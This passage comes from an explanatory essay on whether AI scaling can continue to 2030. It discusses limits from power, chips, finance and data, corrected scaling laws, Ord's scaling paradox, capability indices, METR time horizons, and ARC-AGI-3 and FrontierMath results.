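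This is why the different-class view, so far as it relies on scaling, depends on AI crossing some threshold before the growth slows. The threshold might be the ability to do most paid mental work, which would bring in enough money to keep the expansion going, or the ability to do AI research, which would reduce the need for more compute. If models reach neither, further increases in compute will take much longer. At five times a year, training compute grows a hundredfold in just under three years. If spending and run length stayed flat and only chip performance per dollar improved, at the present 49 percent a year, the same increase would take eleven and a half years. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference, and progress would not stop. But forecasts of general intelligence around 2030 that are based on the trend in compute would lose most of their support.

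### Electric power

In a 2024 report, Epoch AI judged power to be the limit that scaling would most likely hit first. Its example was a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, about 5,000 times the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. Llama's run used 16,000 H100s and needed about 27 megawatts, or 1,700 watts per chip including cooling and other equipment. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030 and less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed again. Making the run three times as long would cut the power needed at any moment to a third. Together these savings come to a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

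The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so it could supply that much. Delivering it to one place is harder. Aluminium smelters, which are among the industrial sites that use the most power, draw around one gigawatt, and the newest American power stations of over 3 gigawatts took about five years to build. Epoch AI thought a single campus could have 2 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and that one company could use 2 to 45 gigawatts by spreading a training run over several sites.

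Construction has gone well since then. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the largest data centres approaching one gigawatt in late 2026, and Epoch estimates that companies can build one of that size in about two years. If the record for power capacity at a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 6 gigawatts around the start of 2029. Companies have also found power outside the grid. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reported in 2025 that Colossus ran on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power.

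### Chips and memory

The 2024 report projected that by 2030 manufacturers would make enough chips for a training run on the equivalent of 100 million H100s, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. About 20 million AI chips had been sold in total by the end of 2025. The main bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

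Memory is still scarce. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes it as "becoming a binding constraint as models scale", and notes that two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM (ordinary working memory) and most of its high-bandwidth memory. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent in the year, although newer chips were doing more for each dollar. The rise in rental prices means that demand is growing faster than supply.

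New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may just be waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. The 2024 report also considered a limit that suppliers cannot remove, which is that training has to do many operations in sequence and each takes some minimum time. On present designs, this would limit a training run to at least 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, well above anything planned for this decade.

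### Money

Until recently the big technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's finding that capital expenditure at the five largest spenders was growing by about 70 percent a year, while the cash generated by their businesses was growing by 23 percent. If those trends continued, spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that the cash Amazon had left after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its business brought in 30 percent more cash.

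Companies can borrow or sell shares, and they have begun to. Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity. In August Epoch AI examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But outside investors expect returns, and the assets wear out quickly. Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), contrasts data centres, whose hardware needs frequent replacement, with railways, which last a century. Britain could keep using its railway lines long after investors had stopped paying for new ones, but AI companies may have to spend a growing share of their budgets on replacing old chips. A loss of investor confidence would therefore affect the supply of compute within a few years.

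### Text, and what can replace it

Pablo Villalobos and co-authors at Epoch AI forecast in 2022 that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they forecast that models would use up the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. If training sets kept growing 2.6 times a year, as they did from GPT-3 to Llama, they would pass the roughly 500 trillion words of the indexed web around 2028, even if developers filtered none of it out.

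Epoch AI was more optimistic in its 2024 report because it counted more sources of data. Images, video and audio might triple the supply, and models can train on the same text more than once. It estimated the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The top of that range is over 3,000 times the bottom, so the usefulness of these other sources is still very uncertain.

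Developers have since turned to two substitutes, synthetic data (text that models write to train other models) and training environments (sets of automatically scored tasks for reinforcement learning). In these environments, the model produces its own training material, and the supply depends on how many good tasks people can design and how much compute they can afford. Epoch AI's capability index has risen faster since such training produced the first reasoning models in September 2024, so a shortage of text has not yet slowed measured progress. It is less clear how far the method extends, because many kinds of work, such as planning a business strategy, cannot be scored automatically.

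### Growth to 2030, or a slowdown from 2027

The case for continued growth is that every physical limit still leaves room for it. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* says that electric power is unlikely to delay scaling before 2028 and will probably be manageable afterwards, and that the data problem can be overcome. It acknowledges that investors might lose interest but sees little sign of that. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's, a level that growth of five times a year would reach by early 2029. However, the 2024 report asked only whether such a run was feasible and did not predict that anyone would pay for it.

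Several changes that fall close together could slow the growth of training compute. Training runs reach their maximum useful length around 2027, and the largest companies' spending is overtaking their cash flow. Epoch AI surveyed building sites in June and found none that would be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, although it expected two very large ones to restore the trend soon after. If training compute grew only as fast as the supply of new chips, at 2.5 times a year, the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would come around the start of 2032, three years later than on the present trend.

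Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, expects progress to slow too. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+" rather than in 2026, because new compute was about to arrive and larger pretraining runs could still bring gains. He thinks reinforcement learning improves only abilities with verifiable rewards, and that letting models work longer on each question raises costs steeply. A test that doesn't account for cost could therefore show steady progress even after progress at an affordable price had slowed.

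*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord, points out that effective compute could keep growing even if investment levels off as a share of GDP. It assumes that better algorithms make compute go three times as far each year and that hardware improves 1.4-fold, which together give a tenfold gain in effective compute every 1.6 years. This is a good answer to anyone who expects progress to stop, but a weaker one to Ord, who predicts only slowing. It also assumes that algorithms will keep improving at the same rate. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need compute, so slower growth in compute could also slow progress in algorithms.

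## What each increase in compute and data buys

The second premise of the different-class argument is that models become more capable as compute and data grow. Scaling laws are the most precise evidence for this. Researchers train many small models, record the loss each one reaches, and fit a formula that predicts the loss of larger models, which are usually too expensive to train more than once.

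Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known formula of this kind. They used over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/Nᵃ is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. Together these two terms make up the reducible error, which shrinks as N and D grow. From their results, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

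Some of those numbers were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The reported margins of error were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors confirmed, and the paper had rounded the constants too much. The corrected formula is

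L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the corrected formula, a perfect predictor has a loss of 1.82. Chinchilla's limited size adds 0.08 and its limited data adds about the same, for a loss of 1.97. This is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 14 percent each time, compared with about 16 percent for a perfect predictor. By this measure Chinchilla was already close to the limit in 2022, though it was a long way from doing most mental work.

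The formula also shows how to divide compute between model size and training text. For GPT-3 it gives an extra error of 0.06 for size and 0.13 for data, so more text could have lowered the error much more than more parameters could. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

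### How much compute halves the error

Training compute is about 6ND. Under the formula, the best way to divide a given budget keeps the two extra errors in a fixed ratio, so halving the reducible error means halving each of them. Halving A/Nᵃ requires multiplying N by 2^(1/a). With the 2022 constants, the two factors are

2^(1/0.34) ≈ 7.7 for parameters, and 2^(1/0.28) ≈ 11.9 for tokens.

Compute has to grow about 91-fold, the product of the two factors. If it grows fivefold a year, this takes ln 91 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 2.8 years. With the corrected constants, the factors are 7.3 and 6.7, so compute has to grow 49-fold, which takes 2.4 years.

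*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier scaling law, in which loss is proportional to C^−0.050, where C is compute used optimally. Under this law, halving the loss takes a much larger increase in compute, by a factor of 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰, or about a million.

| Scaling law | What is halved | Extra compute | Years at 5× a year | Years at 2.5× a year |
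|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Whole loss | 1,000,000× | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible error | 91× | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Reducible error | 49× | 2.4 | 4.2 |

The last column assumes that training compute grows only as fast as the supply of new chips.

Much of the gap between a million and 91 comes from measuring different things. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no minimum loss, E, so the loss can fall towards zero. The later formula has a minimum of 1.82, so nobody could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.97. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, add that Kaplan and colleagues studied small models and left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which are a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song applied the 2022 formula with those same choices, they got exponents of 0.066 to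 0.069. Kaplan and colleagues had reported 0.057 for a slightly different measure of compute, so the two laws give roughly similar results for small models.

The formula is less certain to hold for today's largest models. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found it accurate to within about 1 percent in the middle of the range tested, but off by several percent where model size and data were most out of balance. An error of several percent is serious because the reducible part is only about 8 percent of Chinchilla's loss. Unbalanced models are also common. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is about the best ratio if training is the only cost, but developers now often train small models on far more text per parameter because small models are cheaper to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

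Videau and colleagues correct most of these errors by raising the sum of the two terms to a power: L = E + (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵏ. When *k* differs from 1, the benefit of more text depends on the model's size. Their main experiments used at most 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per model, less than a hundred-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Halving times for frontier models are therefore extrapolations, even if the law has held over a very wide range.

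### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that people have drawn the wrong lesson from these laws. He says AI's progress has been impressive over time but very poor per unit of compute. The laws are smooth and have held for a long time, but they predict small gains from large increases in compute. If accuracy is one divided by the loss, then on Kaplan and colleagues' figures the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow that steeply.

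Ord finds the same pattern in a newer kind of scaling. OpenAI's charts for o1, one of its first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), show accuracy on a mathematics competition rising in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore takes several times as much compute as the last. In his view, better algorithms don't change this. They cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but the next improvement still takes many times more compute than the previous one.

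Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, halving the whole loss takes a million-fold increase in compute. Halving the reducible error takes an increase of between 49 and 91 times, which the industry has been achieving every two to three years. Ord used the larger figure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, when he said that halving the error again would take another million-fold increase and that after one more halving "probably it's game over". Ord also notes that Hoffmann and colleagues' results are worse than a power law, because their curve flattens as the loss falls. This is true of the whole loss, but the curve flattens because the loss is approaching a minimum set by the unpredictability of text, and a model doesn't have to guess every writer's next word to write a working program.

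Ord's own examples suggest that halving the reducible error can be worth a lot. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. On the corrected formula, a 70-fold increase cuts the reducible error by slightly more than half if developers divide the compute well. Ord agrees that each step brought a very noticeable improvement. He also accepts that practical effects may scale much better than error does, and that revenue could grow faster than costs. Scaling could therefore be a good investment even though it is expensive, at least until money, power or chips run out.

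The scaling paradox gives strong reason to expect that further progress will require large increases in compute and data, but much weaker reason to expect that the progress will be too small to matter, because a model's loss is a poor guide to what people can do with it.

### The same progress on other scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to measure ability more directly. According to Epoch AI, it combines results from over three dozen benchmarks, with at least four for each model. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, reaching 162.5 by June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The 90 percent confidence interval for that model runs from 159 to 166, a range equal to about half a year of progress, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one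 model is more capable than another.

Fourteen points a year sounds modest beside a fivefold increase in compute, but that impression depends on how such a scale works. For a similar index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty, and *s* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The odds of a correct answer are then e^(s(θ − d)), so each equal rise in θ multiplies the odds by the same factor. If one step triples the odds, a model that solves a question 10 percent of the time will solve it 25 percent of the time after one step, then 50, 75 and 90 percent. Steady growth on the index is therefore exponential growth in the odds of success. The percentage itself rises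 fastest in the middle and slows near the top, even though nothing about the model's improvement has changed.

METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, grows exponentially. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length. The table shows horizons that METR published in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, next to the same models' scores on Epoch AI's index.

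| Model | Released | Epoch AI's index | METR's 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 320 minutes |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same score on the index, but Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 1.5 times as long, so the choice of measure can affect the ranking of models as well as the shape of the trend.

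METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The 89-day rate amounts to about 17-fold growth a year, much faster than the growth in training compute. Compute therefore seems to bring increasing returns by this measure, even though its returns diminish sharply when measured by loss.

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, and its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent drop is a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the recent pace, so the correction affects individual models more than the trend. A bigger problem is that the strongest models solve nearly all of METR's tasks, which leaves too few to measure how much more they could do. METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warns that measurements above 16 hours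 are unreliable with its present tasks. The horizons of the strongest models in late 2026 are therefore unknown, and nobody can use them to show whether the exponential trend has continued.

A simple model by Ord may explain why the horizon can grow so fast. He proposes that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. If that chance is 1 percent, the agent has an even chance of finishing a 69-minute task, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. If it falls to 0.5 percent, the agent can complete tasks twice as long at the same success rate, even though a user would hardly notice the change on any one step.

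Under the same model, a long horizon may be less useful than it sounds. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. An even chance of success may be enough for a company that can easily check the result, for example by running a program's tests, but a company that can't would have to give the agent much shorter tasks.

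### More compute or better methods

Better text prediction seems unlikely to explain the growth in horizons by itself. The horizon grew about 90-fold in the 32 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In Ord's model, this means the chance of failure per minute fell by the same factor. If training compute grew fivefold a year over that time, the scaling laws predict that the reducible error in text prediction roughly halved. The failure rate need not track prediction error, since an agent can fail for reasons largely unrelated to predicting text, but the difference suggests that developers changed more than the size of their training runs.

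Algorithms have become more efficient, needing less compute to reach a given result, so the results of larger training runs arrive sooner. According to the Epoch AI estimates that Ord uses, better algorithms account for about 40 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Under the 2022 formula, combining their threefold yearly gain with fivefold yearly growth in compute would cut the time to halve the reducible error from 2.8 years to about 1.7.

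Progress appears to have sped up since 2024. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It found acceleration on the first three. The best predictions for those three came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the other models gain only 6 points a year on the capabilities index.

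DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, scored 133 on the capabilities index. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning on the same base model to make the reasoning model R1, which scored nearly 140 in January 2025. That gain equals about a year's progress at the pace of non-reasoning models, and it didn't require a new pretraining run. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model and OpenAI's largest at the time, scored 138 in February. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released a month earlier, scored 141. Their confidence intervals overlap slightly, but o3-mini had at least caught up with the much larger GPT-4.5.

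The cause of the acceleration is hard to identify because developers increased reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and gave them more compute for each answer, all within a few months. Epoch AI does not try to separate these effects. Tools may also have helped. WeirdML, the one measure that showed no acceleration, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which may explain why WeirdML showed no acceleration. An acceleration could also have gone undetected, because there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

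This evidence counts against the simplest version of the different-class argument, in which larger pretraining runs bring general intelligence by themselves, but not against scaling more broadly. Reinforcement learning and long answers use a great deal of compute, and they gave developers new ways to use it after progress from pretraining alone had begun to look slow. Reasoning models are a good example of Sutton's lesson that methods which can use more computation work best in the end.

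Some of the recent speed may have been temporary. A company can increase the share of its compute that goes to reinforcement learning much faster than it can increase the total, but only until that share is large. The index had shown no slowdown by the summer of 2026, but it rose 14 points a year while developers were finding new uses for compute as well as adding more of it. Extending that rate to 2030 assumes that they will keep finding new uses.

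### The price of an ability

The cost of training frontier models is growing 3.5-fold a year, and some new models also cost more to use. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 2.5 times its current prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's main index at about 40 percent of the cost per task. Token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a task because models differ in how many tokens they need.

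The compute needed to run a model at a given level of ability can fall quickly after the frontier passes that level. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 129 on Epoch AI's index. In April 2026 Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored 142. Gemma is one-thirteenth the size, so it needs far less compute per token, though it may write more tokens before it answers. It didn't necessarily take less compute to train, since developers often train small models for a long time.

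Gemma, a fairly small model, also scored about the same as o1, which had been the best model in the world 16 months earlier, in December 2024. The steep costs Ord describes therefore apply mainly to whoever wants the next improvement first. Most businesses can wait a year or two and pay much less, so the price of computation is unlikely to be the main reason if AI takes decades to spread through the economy.

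## Whether the gains amount to general intelligence

Longer time horizons and higher index scores show that models have improved, but the third premise of the different-class argument also requires the gains to be general. Writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) define "general" differently, and the evidence looks much stronger under some definitions than others.

### Breadth, learning and replacement

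The usual definition of general intelligence concerns breadth. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing on the term, describes a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. The definition doesn't depend on how the system acquired its abilities.

In 2019 François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, given what a system already knows and how much practice it gets. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), he objects that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI in 2002, also wanted systems that could learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when the systems were built, according to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*.

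OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence in more commercial terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the standard is whether AI can replace workers.

A bright school-leaver does well on Chollet's definition and badly on the other two, since she learns fast but can't yet practise law or design a bridge. Narayanan and Kapoor describe roughly the opposite case in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They imagine a much better version of o3, an OpenAI model that searches the web and runs programs while it reasons. Language models play chess poorly, but this one would play at a superhuman level by downloading a chess engine. It might beat people at enough tasks to count as AGI on the usual definition, but it could not learn a lasting new skill from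 experience unless its developer trained it again.

It also wouldn't necessarily replace anyone. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think society shouldn't and won't. They conclude that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world, so laboratory tests can't show whether a system meets it. This objection is weaker for some jobs, such as translation, where a company can try a model on a sample of a translator's real assignments and learn a good deal from the result.

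Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, would rather drop the term AGI. In *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), she suggests that anyone who expects AGI to change everything should name the specific milestone that will do it, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as people. For the different-class argument, the relevant milestone is adaptability more than breadth, because research consists largely of problems that nobody has solved before.

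### Why scores on different tests rise together

The case for generality starts with how language models are trained. Developers used to build separate programs for translating, summarising and judging the tone of a text. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) recounts how researchers recast such tasks as questions for a single language model, then found that scaling the model improved its answers to all of them. The paper's explanation is that internet text records the products of human thought, such as arguments and mathematical reasoning, so a model that predicts the text better also gets better at producing them.

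If ability is general, a model that does well on one test should do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) checked this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using 77 models from 21 families (a family is a set of models built in the same way at different sizes). They collected scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. This sum, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. Adding two more sums, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97 percent.

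Within each family this common factor rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = θ log C + ν

S is the model's score on the factor and C is its training compute. Within a model family, every tenfold increase in compute therefore adds the same amount to S. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. Ruan and colleagues also used simple tests and weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent on multi-step tasks. That success is better evidence of generality than the 80 percent, because those tasks played no part in constructing the factor.

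Later studies found the same pattern with other tests and models. Krakauer analysed 19 models on five tests and found that one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores, compared with the 40 to 60 percent psychologists typically find in people. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues examined more than 4,000 openly available models and favoured describing their scores with one general factor plus a separate factor for each test. Larger models scored higher on the general factor almost regardless of who had submitted them or how they were designed. This relationship had a reliability of 0.97 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.53 for raw scores.

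Models that rank high on one test tend to rank high on others, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*. The median correlation is 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories.

### Why a common factor does not prove a general ability

Among schoolchildren aged five to fifteen, height, vocabulary and running speed all rise together. An analyst would find a strong common factor, age, but making a child taller would not improve her vocabulary. Something similar may explain part of the common factor in AI models. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for model size, and in his data it disappeared once he modelled size separately. Krakauer points out that later models are better at nearly everything, and that all models learn from much the same text. When he removed the trend over time,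 the factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so time explains some of the pattern but far from all of it.

Size, unlike age, is something developers can choose, and this helps the different-class view. If making a model bigger improves everything at once, developers may not care whether psychologists would call the result a single ability. It is harder to tell whether the improvement comes from size or from separate work on each skill. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds, which would produce much the same test scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and raising it makes a model better at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers work on every one because customers want models that do everything.

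Epoch AI finds that the common factor accounts for only about half the variation in its data, and it sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the rest. Models that score high on the next largest component are good at long practical tasks and bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest scorers are nearly all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that as models scale, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another.

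The common factor may also have weakened. Krakauer found that, on four tests, it explained 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, and Krakauer treats the split as unproven.

A common factor describes differences between the systems tested, so it cannot reflect a skill that none of them has. If every model scores zero on a test, that test contributes no variation. More data on models would not remove this limit, but comparing them with people exposes it. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), observes that most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.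 No single index can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of task, so the group fitted four abilities instead.

Even if these objections are right, the gains are still broad, but it is uncertain how much a model improves at tasks nobody trained it for. In the contingent world, Epoch AI expects models to keep improving across the board, but only while developers can afford the data and training for each improvement. The argument that AI is a different class of technology would then depend even more on growth in spending, and AI would have no special advantage at work too new to have training data.

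### Tests built to resist training

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure learning directly, with puzzles that are easy for people and unlike what models have seen. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The test looked very hard in early 2025, but by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 percent.

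ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a person:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

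The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 100 actions where that player needed 10 gets 1 percent for the level, and later levels count for more. A score of 60 percent therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 60 percent of the games. At launch, the organisers planned to stop a model after five times the baseline number of actions. A level finished at that limit would still earn 4 percent, so under that rule the scores below 1 percent at launch meant that models were finishing hardly any levels.

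| Model | Tested | Standard harness | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

(The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from an April revision; the original was 0.25 percent.) In July the blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called that model's 7.8 percent scandalously low, because people reliably score over 90, and scandalously high, because its predecessor had scored 0.43. He noted that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued, but with the developer's settings, saturation took only about two months.

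### What the two harnesses show

A harness is the software that presents a game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses used with the same model. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit in its working memory. The better result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

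TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. This suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of earlier moves rather than in working out the rules, and a person who forgot most of her reasoning after every turn would also struggle with these games.

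In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark, because they draw on knowledge of the test, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The distinction is reasonable. With a hand-designed harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game the designers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one, because the intelligence was in the harness. Keeping a model's own reasoning, by contrast, gives it no information about any particular game.

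Both of Astra's scores are therefore legitimate. The one from the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while 99.9 percent is closer to what a customer with access to the same settings could get. The comparison most widely reported in the press, 99.9 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two kinds of score. Even the 38.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol is not quite comparable with Astra's 99.9, since OpenAI measured it itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls the gain a tripling, but 38.3 is nearly five times the official score of 7.8, so the company's own runs presumably began from a higher baseline.

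The best score on the like-for-like measure still rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months. ARC Prize adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. This is a real gain by Chollet's definition, because using few actions in an unfamiliar game means learning from little experience. But ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

The ARC-AGI-3 games may no longer have been entirely unfamiliar to Claude Opus 5. Its developers worked on it after the format became public, so they could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its result with one from Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, in Witness than in ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics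 before its first move, but did worse than Claude Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Training on similar puzzles would produce this pattern. GPT-6 Astra came later still, so the same doubt applies to its score until someone tests it on kinds of games that no developer could have anticipated.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, tests depth of skill instead. Its problems are original, so a model can't recite known solutions, and a program can check each answer. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 percent when the tier appeared in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Between the two scores, Epoch AI corrected errors and reduced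 the tier from 50 problems to 43, but this hardly affects a rise of that size.

These results challenge arguments made in 2025 that language models could not do original mathematics or learn an unfamiliar game. They are weaker evidence about work in which nobody can quickly check an answer.

### Where ability remains uneven

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four abilities show roughly how uneven the best models were just before Astra's release. The models had surpassed every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge. They were reaching the level of a skilled generalist on long practical tasks. They had probably surpassed the average person, but not experts, on abstract puzzles.

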